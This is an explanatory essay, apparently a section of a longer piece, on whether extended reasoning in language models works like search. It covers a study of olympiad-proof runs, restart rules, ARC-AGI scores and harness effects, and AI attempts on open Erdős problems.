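If a long run works like a series of fresh attempts, short runs should predict how often long ones succeed. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) tested this on olympiad proofs with runs of up to 1.6 million tokens. Short runs alone gave good predictions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the prediction also required measuring how long the model takes to complete a proof once it has the main idea.

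### Problems, blocks and sketches

The test has 57 proof problems. A panel of medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) chose 35 of them from 2026 competitions, including 12 from China's team selection test and three from the IMO itself. The researchers call this set AOBench. The other 22 come from the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Models are more likely to have seen these 22 in training, because they have been public since 2025. Neither set includes geometry, because models tend to solve geometry problems with long algebraic calculations that are very hard for people to check.

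The four models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. They could run code but not search the web. Hasan and colleagues divided each run into blocks of 200,000 tokens and had another model grade the latest complete proof at the end of each block. A problem counted as solved if the proof scored at least 5 out of 7.

For each problem, every model made 24 short attempts of one block and three long attempts of up to eight blocks. It also made three sketched runs of up to eight blocks, in which the prompt contained a strategy of at most 25 words. In total, each model made 171 long attempts and 171 sketched runs.

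One problem, from Romania's team selection test, is to determine whether an infinite sequence of positive integers can exist in which, from some point on, each term is the product of all earlier terms divided by their sum. The sketch's strategy is to show that each running sum divides the cube of the previous one, then compare how many times each prime divides the terms and the sums. The model still has to prove every step and combine the steps into a contradiction. Because a sketch leaves much of the mathematics to find, carrying out a strategy can itself involve search.

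### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

The theory splits a successful run into two stages. In each block, a run that has no workable strategy finds one with probability a. The chance that it first finds one in block k is then a × (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹. Let e(j) be the chance that it completes the proof within j blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy. A run of K blocks that finds its strategy in block k has K − k + 1 blocks to complete it, so its overall chance of success is

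s(K) = Σ a × (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹ × e(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K.

Mathematicians call a sum of this form a convolution. For two blocks it has only two terms:

s(2) = a × e(2) + (1 − a) × a × e(1).

Suppose a is 0.1, e(1) is 0.5 and e(2) is 0.8. A two-block attempt then succeeds with probability 0.08 + 0.045 = 12.5%. A one-block attempt succeeds with probability q = a × e(1) = 5%, so at least one of two separate attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The longer attempt does better because it can use the second block to develop a strategy found in the first, which a restart would discard.

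If a run always finds a strategy and completes it in the same block, every e(j) is 1 and the sum reduces to 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, the formula for a memoryless search. It then makes no difference how the budget is divided. The next table applies the formula to a budget of eight blocks, with a = 0.1 throughout.

| Attempts | Always completed in one block | Completed 50% of the time in one block, 80% in two or more | Completed 50% of the time, however many blocks |
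|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of one block | 57% | 34% | 34% |
| Four of two blocks | 57% | 41% | 33% |
| Two of four blocks | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| One of eight blocks | 57% | 44% | 28% |

In the last column, short attempts do better. Extra time never helps a run complete its strategy, so half of all long runs would still fail after unlimited tokens. New attempts avoid this ceiling because each can find a strategy that works. Hasan and colleagues proved that one-block attempts are always best when the chance of completing a strategy stays constant below 100%. They also proved that a single long attempt is best on very hard problems, where the chance of finding a strategy is small enough, if the chance of completing it keeps rising with time.

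For a budget of two blocks, some algebra shows when the long attempt wins:

e(2) − e(1) > a × e(1) × (1 − e(1)).

The left side is the gain from a second block on the same strategy. The right side is the chance that a restart finds a strategy again and completes it after the first attempt failed to. In the example, the right side is only 0.025 because a restarted run has just a one in ten chance of finding another strategy, so a second block has to raise the completion rate by only 2.5 points.

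The formula has no term for a run that abandons a failed strategy and finds another, as an ideal search would. But the measurements allow for some switching, because any valid proof from a sketched run counts, even if it departs from the sketch.

### Predicting the long runs

The researchers based their predictions only on the short attempts, which give q for each problem, and the sketched runs, which give e. They calculated a as q / e(1). If a model solves a problem in six of 24 short attempts and completes two of three sketched runs in the first block, a is 0.25 / (2/3) = 37.5%. This estimate is rough because there are only three sketched runs per problem. It would have been 25% if all three had finished in the first block and 75% if only one had.

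A second version of the theory reduces this noise by assuming that a model's values on the 57 problems come from shared distributions, which the researchers estimated from the same measurement runs. An unusual result on one problem then counts for less.

They compared predicted and actual numbers of solved runs after each of the eight blocks. The table gives the root mean square error, in solved runs out of 171.

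| Model | Short attempts that succeeded | Error of memoryless formula | Error with execution modeled | Error with execution and shared distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 2.40 | 3.04 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 3.96 | 4.25 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.6% | 7.16 | 3.68 | 2.87 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 27.0% | 8.26 | 6.54 | 6.25 |

GPT-5.5 completed 162 of its 171 sketched runs in the first block, so the theory predicts it should follow the memoryless formula closely, and it did. But this was an easy test, because about 138 of its 171 long attempts had succeeded after one block, leaving only 33 for the formula to get wrong. GPT-5.4 is a more informative test because about half of its long attempts were still unsolved after the first block. Even so, the formula was off by only four runs.

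Opus 4.8 completed 113 of its sketched runs in the first block and 153 within eight blocks, so it often had a workable strategy but needed more time to carry it out. Modeling execution cut the error from 7.16 to 2.87. Shared distributions alone do not explain the improvement, since adding them to the memoryless formula left the error at 7.20. As the theory predicts, the improvement came on the 28 problems where at least one sketched run failed to finish in the first block. Modeling execution reduced the error on those problems from 5.50 to 1.86 but did not help on the other 29.

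The theory also predicted how Opus would do when its eight blocks were split into two attempts of four blocks each. For this split, the error fell from 9.16 to 2.96. With both ways of spending the budget combined, the error fell by 5.31 solved runs (95% interval 2.29 to 5.95). For GPT-5.4 and Muse, the corresponding intervals include zero.

In another test, Hasan and colleagues kept Opus's execution rate at its first-block value for the whole run, as in the last column of the earlier table, and the error rose to 19.47. Opus's runs therefore did not usually stay stuck after failing to complete a proof in one block.

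Even for Opus, the memoryless formula was off by only 7.16 runs out of 171, or about four percentage points. Modeling execution improved the predictions for single problems much less than it improved those for the overall curve. In runs of up to four blocks, it reduced Opus's average error per problem from 0.93 to 0.86 solved runs out of six.

### What a memoryless curve says about search

A curve can be memoryless even if each run keeps a record of its failures, because a record makes little difference when a run tries only a few of many possible candidates.

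A memoryless curve does not rule out search either, because some well-known search programs produce one. *A Mixture-Model for the Behaviour of SLS Algorithms for SAT* discusses programs that look for a solution to a logic problem by making small, partly random changes to a candidate. On hard problems, their run times tend to closely follow an exponential distribution, the continuous version of the memoryless formula. Their chance of success in the next second therefore hardly depends on how long they have already run.

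### A hint after three failed blocks

The theory assumes that a strategy is equally useful no matter when it appears in a run. To test this, the researchers took attempts on AOBench that had not produced an acceptable proof after three blocks (600,000 tokens) and continued each for one more block, either without help or with the sketch. They compared these with one-block runs that started with the sketch on the same problems.

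| Model | Attempts | Solved without sketch | Solved with sketch at the start | Solved with sketch after three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 8 | 30 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 71 | 1 | 34 | 17 |

Once the GPT models and Opus were given the sketch, their 600,000 tokens of earlier unsuccessful work neither helped nor hurt. Many of these runs had failed because they lacked an idea that can be stated in 25 words. This is some evidence that long traces do not by themselves damage later reasoning, at least in these models. Feng and colleagues found that removing failed attempts from a trace raised its chance of success, but they started from traces that had ended in wrong answers and did not supply a new strategy.

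The benefit depended on the sketch's content. When the researchers paired each AOBench problem with the sketch for a different problem in the same area, all four models did slightly or much worse than with no sketch. Opus solved 41 of 105 one-block runs with the wrong sketch, 45 with none and 73 with the right one. Muse solved 13, 24 and 48, respectively. The researchers did not test larger budgets, where an ideal search should recover from a misleading strategy.

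Results also depended little on which correct strategy the sketch described. On 38 problems, the researchers replaced the original sketch with one of a different valid proof. The number of solved runs out of 114 went from 109 to 111 for GPT-5.5, from 88 to 82 for Opus and from 58 to 66 for Muse.

### Where the theory fails for Muse

Muse Spark 1.2 departs from the theory. It solved half as many problems when the sketch came late, so its earlier work did hinder it. It also became less likely to find a strategy as a run went on. To measure this decline, the researchers added a fitted factor to the formula that multiplies the chance of a first discovery with each further block. The factor was between 0.97 and 1 for the other three models, which means almost no extra decline. For Muse it was 0.69, so by the fourth block a first discovery was a third as likely as the original formula implies.

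Some of this decline may come from stopping too early. Muse chose to end 38 of its 171 long attempts without having produced an acceptable proof. GPT-5.4 did so in 22, Opus in four and GPT-5.5 in none. A larger budget would not help such runs. In terms of search, these are failures of checking, since the solver accepted a wrong proof or gave up with tokens left.

Muse's success in one-block attempts also poorly predicted its success in the first block of longer attempts. It solved 27.0% of problems in a one-block attempt, 32.7% in the first block of an eight-block attempt and 34.8% in the first block of a two-block attempt. When Muse made four attempts of two blocks each, the theory predicted 78.5 successes in 171 trials, but Muse succeeded in 93. Replacing the one-block success rates with the first-block rates from the two-block attempts raised the figure to 94.4. This helps explain the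 error, but it isn't a real prediction because it uses results from the runs it is meant to predict.

The prompt stated each attempt's total budget, and Muse may work differently when that budget is larger. Hasan and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the first block of a long run differs from a short run, so no formula based only on short runs can be fully reliable for such a model.

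### Continuing or starting again

The same quantities give a rule for when to abandon an unsuccessful run. If a run has failed for k blocks, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is

(s(k + 1) − s(k)) / (1 − s(k)).

Continuing a failed run is better than restarting if its chance of succeeding in the next block is higher than q, the chance that a fresh one-block attempt succeeds. In the earlier example with improving execution, the chance after one failed block is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 7.9%, compared with 5% for a fresh attempt, so continuing is better. If execution stays at 50%, the chance is 4.7%, and restarting is slightly better.

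Research on randomized algorithms uses a similar comparison. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) describes an earlier result that restarts save time if, at some point, the expected remaining time of an unfinished run is longer than the expected time of a new one. If run times follow an exponential distribution, the two are always equal, so restarts neither help nor harm. Lorenz also shows that restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean. A program that restarts at the median succeeds in half its attempts, so on average it needs two attempts and at most twice the median time.

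To evaluate the rule for reasoning models, Hasan and colleagues applied it to every problem after each of the first seven blocks. For each choice, they counted how many fewer solved runs it produced in the next block than the better of the two actions would have. The table gives this shortfall, summed over all problems and averaged over checkpoints.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Rule based on the theory |
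|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 | 1.50 |

Opus did better with continuing than with restarting, as its slow execution would suggest. Muse did much better with restarting, which fits its early stopping and declining rate of discovery. The rule beat both fixed policies for three of the models but lost to always restarting for Muse. Choosing the better fixed policy for each model in hindsight would have lost 1.79 runs on average, 0.29 more than the rule, so the rule's advantage is small and the ranking could change with more runs.

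The rule also needs a sketch from a known solution, which a user would not normally have and which nobody has for an unsolved problem. The researchers tried to predict a model's results on 19 problems without sketches, using shared distributions learned from the other 38. For Opus, the average error was 5.04 solved runs out of 114, compared with 6.24 for the memoryless formula and 3.40 when sketches for the 19 problems were available. Some of what was learned about how slowly Opus completes proofs therefore applies to new problems, but for GPT-5.5 the memoryless formula was still more accurate.

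In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) made a similar comparison with two small open models on 89 problems from the MATH benchmark. Bulut cut traces at various points, sampled continuations of about 1,000 reasoning tokens, and compared them with fresh attempts that had the same total budget, including the tokens already spent on the trace. In all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing succeeded more often, by a median of 31 percentage points. But these cases favour continuing, because Bulut had selected their traces for a high success rate when continued from the last cut. The nine belong to a group of 13 cases, and in 11 of those, fresh attempts with a larger budget reached the chosen success threshold of 75%. The existing trace mostly saved tokens rather than making otherwise unreachable solutions possible.

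The two small models also responded differently to longer fresh attempts. On problems from the same set, excluding those solved almost at once, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10 to 12%.

### Cumulative success and the grader

This experiment can't test the first prediction for an ideal search, that accuracy never falls with a larger budget. Hasan and colleagues count a long attempt as solved from the first block that contains an acceptable proof, even if the model later replaces that proof with a wrong one. Their curves therefore can't fall, even if the accuracy of the final proofs falls.

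Their software also makes the model criticize and revise its proofs, so a long run is not one uninterrupted trace. The software can replace older text with a summary once the context reaches about 900,000 tokens, and a full run of 1.6 million tokens may exceed that. Opus's gains in later blocks could come as much from these rounds of criticism as from what the model would do unprompted. Because the models could run code, some of the search may have happened in programs and not in the written reasoning.

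The grader was GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had a reference solution for each problem. IMO medalists checked it by grading 50 proofs without seeing its scores. In 48 cases, they agreed with it on whether the problem was solved. The grader rejected the other two proofs, which the medalists accepted, and whenever the exact scores differed, the grader's was lower. A strict grader can make success appear later than it happened. If it rejects a correct but unclear proof after the first block and accepts a clearer version after the third, the strategy will seem to have taken three blocks to carry out.

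Other models have been much less reliable at grading such proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted subtle errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 United States olympiad. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts reached 0.76 with each other, while every model tested stayed below 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Some models scored the proofs far too high, and Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many out of seven. The two results are compatible because deciding whether a proof passes is easier than assigning an exact score, and errors planted to deceive a grader are probably harder to find than a solver's own mistakes.

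A grader might also favour proofs from its own model family, which here would benefit the two GPT models. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated grading on university-level proofs, found this favouritism negligible compared with general leniency. If the bias were constant, it would affect short and long attempts alike, so it would distort comparisons between models more than the shape of each model's curve.

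Hasan and colleagues intend their theory to predict results, not to explain what happens during the reasoning. They never observed when the model found its strategy in a run, and inferred the rate of discovery from success rates with and without a sketch. A model that builds a proof gradually, without a single moment of discovery, could produce the same numbers. The researchers graded every run at the end of each block, so their scores could at least show how often a model found a proof and then lost it.

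## Unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI and unsolved mathematics

Models usually know the methods needed to solve a new olympiad problem. Training gives less guidance on puzzles whose rules the model has to work out and on unsolved mathematics. If reasoning traces are searches, more reasoning should still help on these tasks, though from a lower starting point. Most recent results are consistent with this, but they show less about reasoning length than they seem to, because scores on interactive puzzles depend heavily on what the model can retain between moves, and there are very few successes on unsolved problems to plot.

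### Rules inferred from a few grids

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with a certain colour. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

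People find ARC-AGI tasks fairly easy. Two people who took the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the tests. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the foundation gave each task to two to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them solved it.

The tasks are novel in a limited sense. Each has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the test tasks hidden, so a model can't have memorized their answers. But the foundation has published hundreds of similar tasks, and developers can train models on those and on imitations of them.

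A solver could treat such a task as a search over candidate rules. It can check each rule by applying it to the example pairs, but a wrong rule may fit all the examples and still fail on the new grid. Accuracy should therefore level off below 100%, as in the earlier example of a search that stops at the first candidate its faulty check accepts.

### Effort on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 became well known in December 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden tasks. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. The gain per tenfold increase in computation was

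(87.5 − 75.7) / log₁₀ 172 ≈ 5.3 percentage points.

The two results came from 6 and 1,024 attempts per task, so nearly all the extra computation went into parallel sampling. They therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a longer trace on accuracy. OpenAI had also trained this version on some of the public tasks.

ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models from three companies score exactly 98.5%, and none scores higher. They probably all miss the same few tasks, which may be ambiguous or faulty.

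ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Opus 5's accuracy at two effort levels. Going from "high" to "max" left it at 97.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and raised it from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a gain of two or three tasks.

The foundation also lists which public tasks the model solved at each level, so the two runs can be compared task by task.

| Public tasks | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
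|---|---|---|
| Solved at both levels | 395 | 106 |
| Solved only at "max" | 0 | 8 |
| Solved only at "high" | 1 | 3 |
| Solved at neither level | 4 | 3 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the model solved eight tasks at "max" that it had missed at "high", and lost three that it had solved at "high". If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this favourable to "max" would occur about one time in nine. The model wrote a new trace at each setting and might have missed the same tasks in a second run at "high", so the four losses across both tests don't show that extra reasoning spoiled a right answer.

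These curves are nearly flat, as expected so close to 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes leveling off as typical when a model gets more time to reason.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. The score depends on the number of actions as well as on completing levels. The foundation compares the model's action count with the median for people who completed the level, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

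A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each new screen, passes on its chosen action and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of OpenAI's September 2026 model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

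The next table gives the score and total cost on the hidden games at each effort level. An arrow marks a setting that scored lower than the one above it.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% ↓ | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
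| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% ↓ | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the score rises at every step from "low" to "max", while the cost mostly falls. From "medium" to "max", the score rises by 24 points and the cost drops by 46%, so the gain per tenfold increase in cost, calculated as for o3, would be negative. The total cost depends on the number of actions as well as the reasoning before each one, and a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer actions. Its total cost can therefore fall even when it reasons longer before each action, so cost is a poor measure of reasoning length on these games.

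The drop from 35.2% without reasoning to 17.5% at "low" is the largest in the table. One possible cause is that the Standard harness discards hidden reasoning. Without hidden reasoning, the model has to work things out in visible text, which it can keep as notes. At "low", it may do some of this work in hidden reasoning and lose it. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, but comparing the notes from the two settings would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, the effort setting changed what information the model retained as well as how long it reasoned.

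### What the two harnesses change

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses, including the public games, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter, so longer reasoning can't explain the higher score.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the harness the foundation used at the time. That harness discarded the hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% and output fell by about five-sixths. The company says the model had been working out each game again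 at every turn.

Losing its memory hurt the model's performance more here than in the earlier comparison of systematic and memoryless search, where the solver lost only its record of which candidates had failed. In a game, the model can also lose the rules it has discovered, and without them it can't identify promising moves.

The two added features may not matter equally. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter raised its score by more than 61 points, so most of the gain at that setting probably came from how the harness handled the visible history. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI reports a test with one feature turned on at a time, which would settle this.

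The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Very similar settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, though on the public games, which are easier to study, so Astra's score must also reflect a better model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if all users can access them and they were not developed for the test.

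With the Provider Adapter, more effort hardly changed the score, which had little room to rise. Each increase in effort lowered the cost, by 26% in total.

Astra's play gives some indirect evidence about search. At "max" with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was not finding solutions by trying actions at random. Its notes recorded positions, rules and planned sequences of moves in a compact code. With such a model of the game, a player can try out moves in its reasoning instead of on the board. When ARC Prize used a third harness that let Astra run programs, Astra wrote some search programs, including a maze solver, so part of the search in that setup took place outside the trace.

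ARC Prize also observed that once strong models understand a game's mechanics, they tend to play about as efficiently as people. So progress within a single game seems to come in a jump, like the one-shot profiles that Dean and Boddy described.

### When a test stops being unfamiliar

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November 2026, ARC Prize had reported 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. Developers may have trained these models on similar games. If so, the scores no longer measure reasoning on unfamiliar tasks.

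The older models failed partly because they mistook a new game for one from their training. The models in Gema and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. A model that makes this mistake could use longer reasoning to spend more time on the wrong game. Training on many games of this type would correct the error, but games of this type would then no longer be unfamiliar.

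A researcher named Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a separate set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 improved there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects ARC-AGI-3 to attract the most training effort because it has become a major target. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning, and that judging how broad it is would take detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks.

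Accuracy on hidden tasks can rise a lot when the format is known. In the foundation's annual competition, the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 24% in 2025, at a cost of $0.20 per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026. The tasks stayed secret, and the organizers strictly limit each entry's computation, so most of this rise must come from better methods for this kind of puzzle.

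An effort curve for a single model partly avoids the problem, because all its points share the same training. If the model has practised on similar games, that practice helps at every effort level. The curve still shows how extra effort affects that model's accuracy, but on a familiar type of task with new details.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems have no published solution for a model to memorize. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark of 68 such problems, all posed or popularized by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026.

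The oldest, problem 1, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive integers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two subsets have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A model can solve the problem by proving or disproving the conjecture.

The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language whose software can verify every step. A verified proof is correct unless the software has a fault, so the benchmark's check is close to the perfect one assumed for an ideal search. Using Lean also adds work. In another case, an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may therefore find the right argument but run out of money before formalizing it.

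Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the setup, which brought the number of problems solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
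| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Reaching five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much added three solutions, or about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost. This isn't a proper slope, because some of the money went on problems that Astra had already solved and the setup changed between attempts.

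### A curve with three points

Astra scored two out of 68 on the benchmark, but a pricing error made the run more informative than that score. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in the accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, that they did not yet know Astra's prices and used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra also solved problem 1, at $405, but Epoch did not count this towards the score.

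The same attempts therefore show how Astra would have done with lower caps. It would have solved no problems with a cap of $200, two with $250 and three with $500. An attempt ends once Lean accepts a proof, so the number solved can't fall as the cap rises. This means the curve can't show whether more reasoning ever does harm.

Its slope is almost as uncertain. If the 68 problems are treated as a random sample of their kind, two successes are compatible with a true rate between 0.4% and 10%. One more or one fewer success would greatly change the curve's shape. The cost is only loosely related to reasoning length, since the model could run programs, search a library of 476,000 papers and delegate work to copies of itself.

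Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. Three failures are weak evidence about any single problem, since a model that solves it 20% of the time would fail three times in a row about half the time. Together, the 172 failures imply an average success rate below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence, so another round of attempts at all 56 would be expected to solve at most about one. This split between easy and nearly hopeless problems is an extreme case of the mixture that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

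The two problems that Astra solved only once suggest different uses for extra money. Its benchmark attempt at problem 548 failed after more than $500, but a separate attempt succeeded for $363, so starting again helped more than a larger budget. The solution to problem 571 cost $617, more than the benchmark allowed for any attempt, so a larger budget may have helped there. With one success on each problem and changes in the setup, either difference could be luck.

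After a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. If they are right, separate attempts reached the same result by different routes, as randomized searches would, which makes recall of a single learned proof less likely.

The four proofs of problem 126 each cost at least $154. In a memoryless search with the same average cost, about $211, at least one of four proofs would cost less than $154 95% of the time. This is slight evidence that a proof needs a minimum amount of work after the idea is found, like the execution stage in Hasan and colleagues' theory. Some of that work may have been writing the proof in Lean.

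The failures don't mark a permanent limit either. By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 of the 17 were problems Astra had not solved in the attempts described in the paper. Those results can't extend Astra's curve, because they came from other solvers with different resources.

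### Novelty and difficulty

Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. These problems are new to the model because nobody had an answer to show it, but number theory and graph theory are among its strongest subjects. ARC-AGI-3 was unfamiliar in a different way, because its earliest test-takers had to work out what the task was.

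In an ideal search, novelty should lower the success rate, but accuracy still shouldn't fall as reasoning gets longer. The ARC-AGI results mostly fit this. More effort raised accuracy or left it nearly unchanged, except for Astra's large drop between "none" and "low" with the Standard harness, which a loss of memory may explain. The Erdős results fit the low success rate but can't show whether accuracy rises or falls with more reasoning. The four models that solved nothing could have had a small chance of success on each problem or none at all, like the small A*-trained models that solved no mazes of an unfamiliar type.

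But none of these tests separates novelty from difficulty. The Erdős problems are both less familiar and far harder than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so either could explain a lower success rate. An experiment could change only the appearance of ARC-AGI tasks, for example by replacing the coloured cells with invented symbols and listing them in an unusual order, while keeping the rule and the number of possible rules the same. If the trace is a search and the new format only makes good proposals rarer, a model should need several times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy, and accuracy should still rise with a larger token cap. If accuracy fell with a larger cap only in the unfamiliar format, either the prediction would be wrong for that model or the model's ability to check proposals would also depend on the familiar format.
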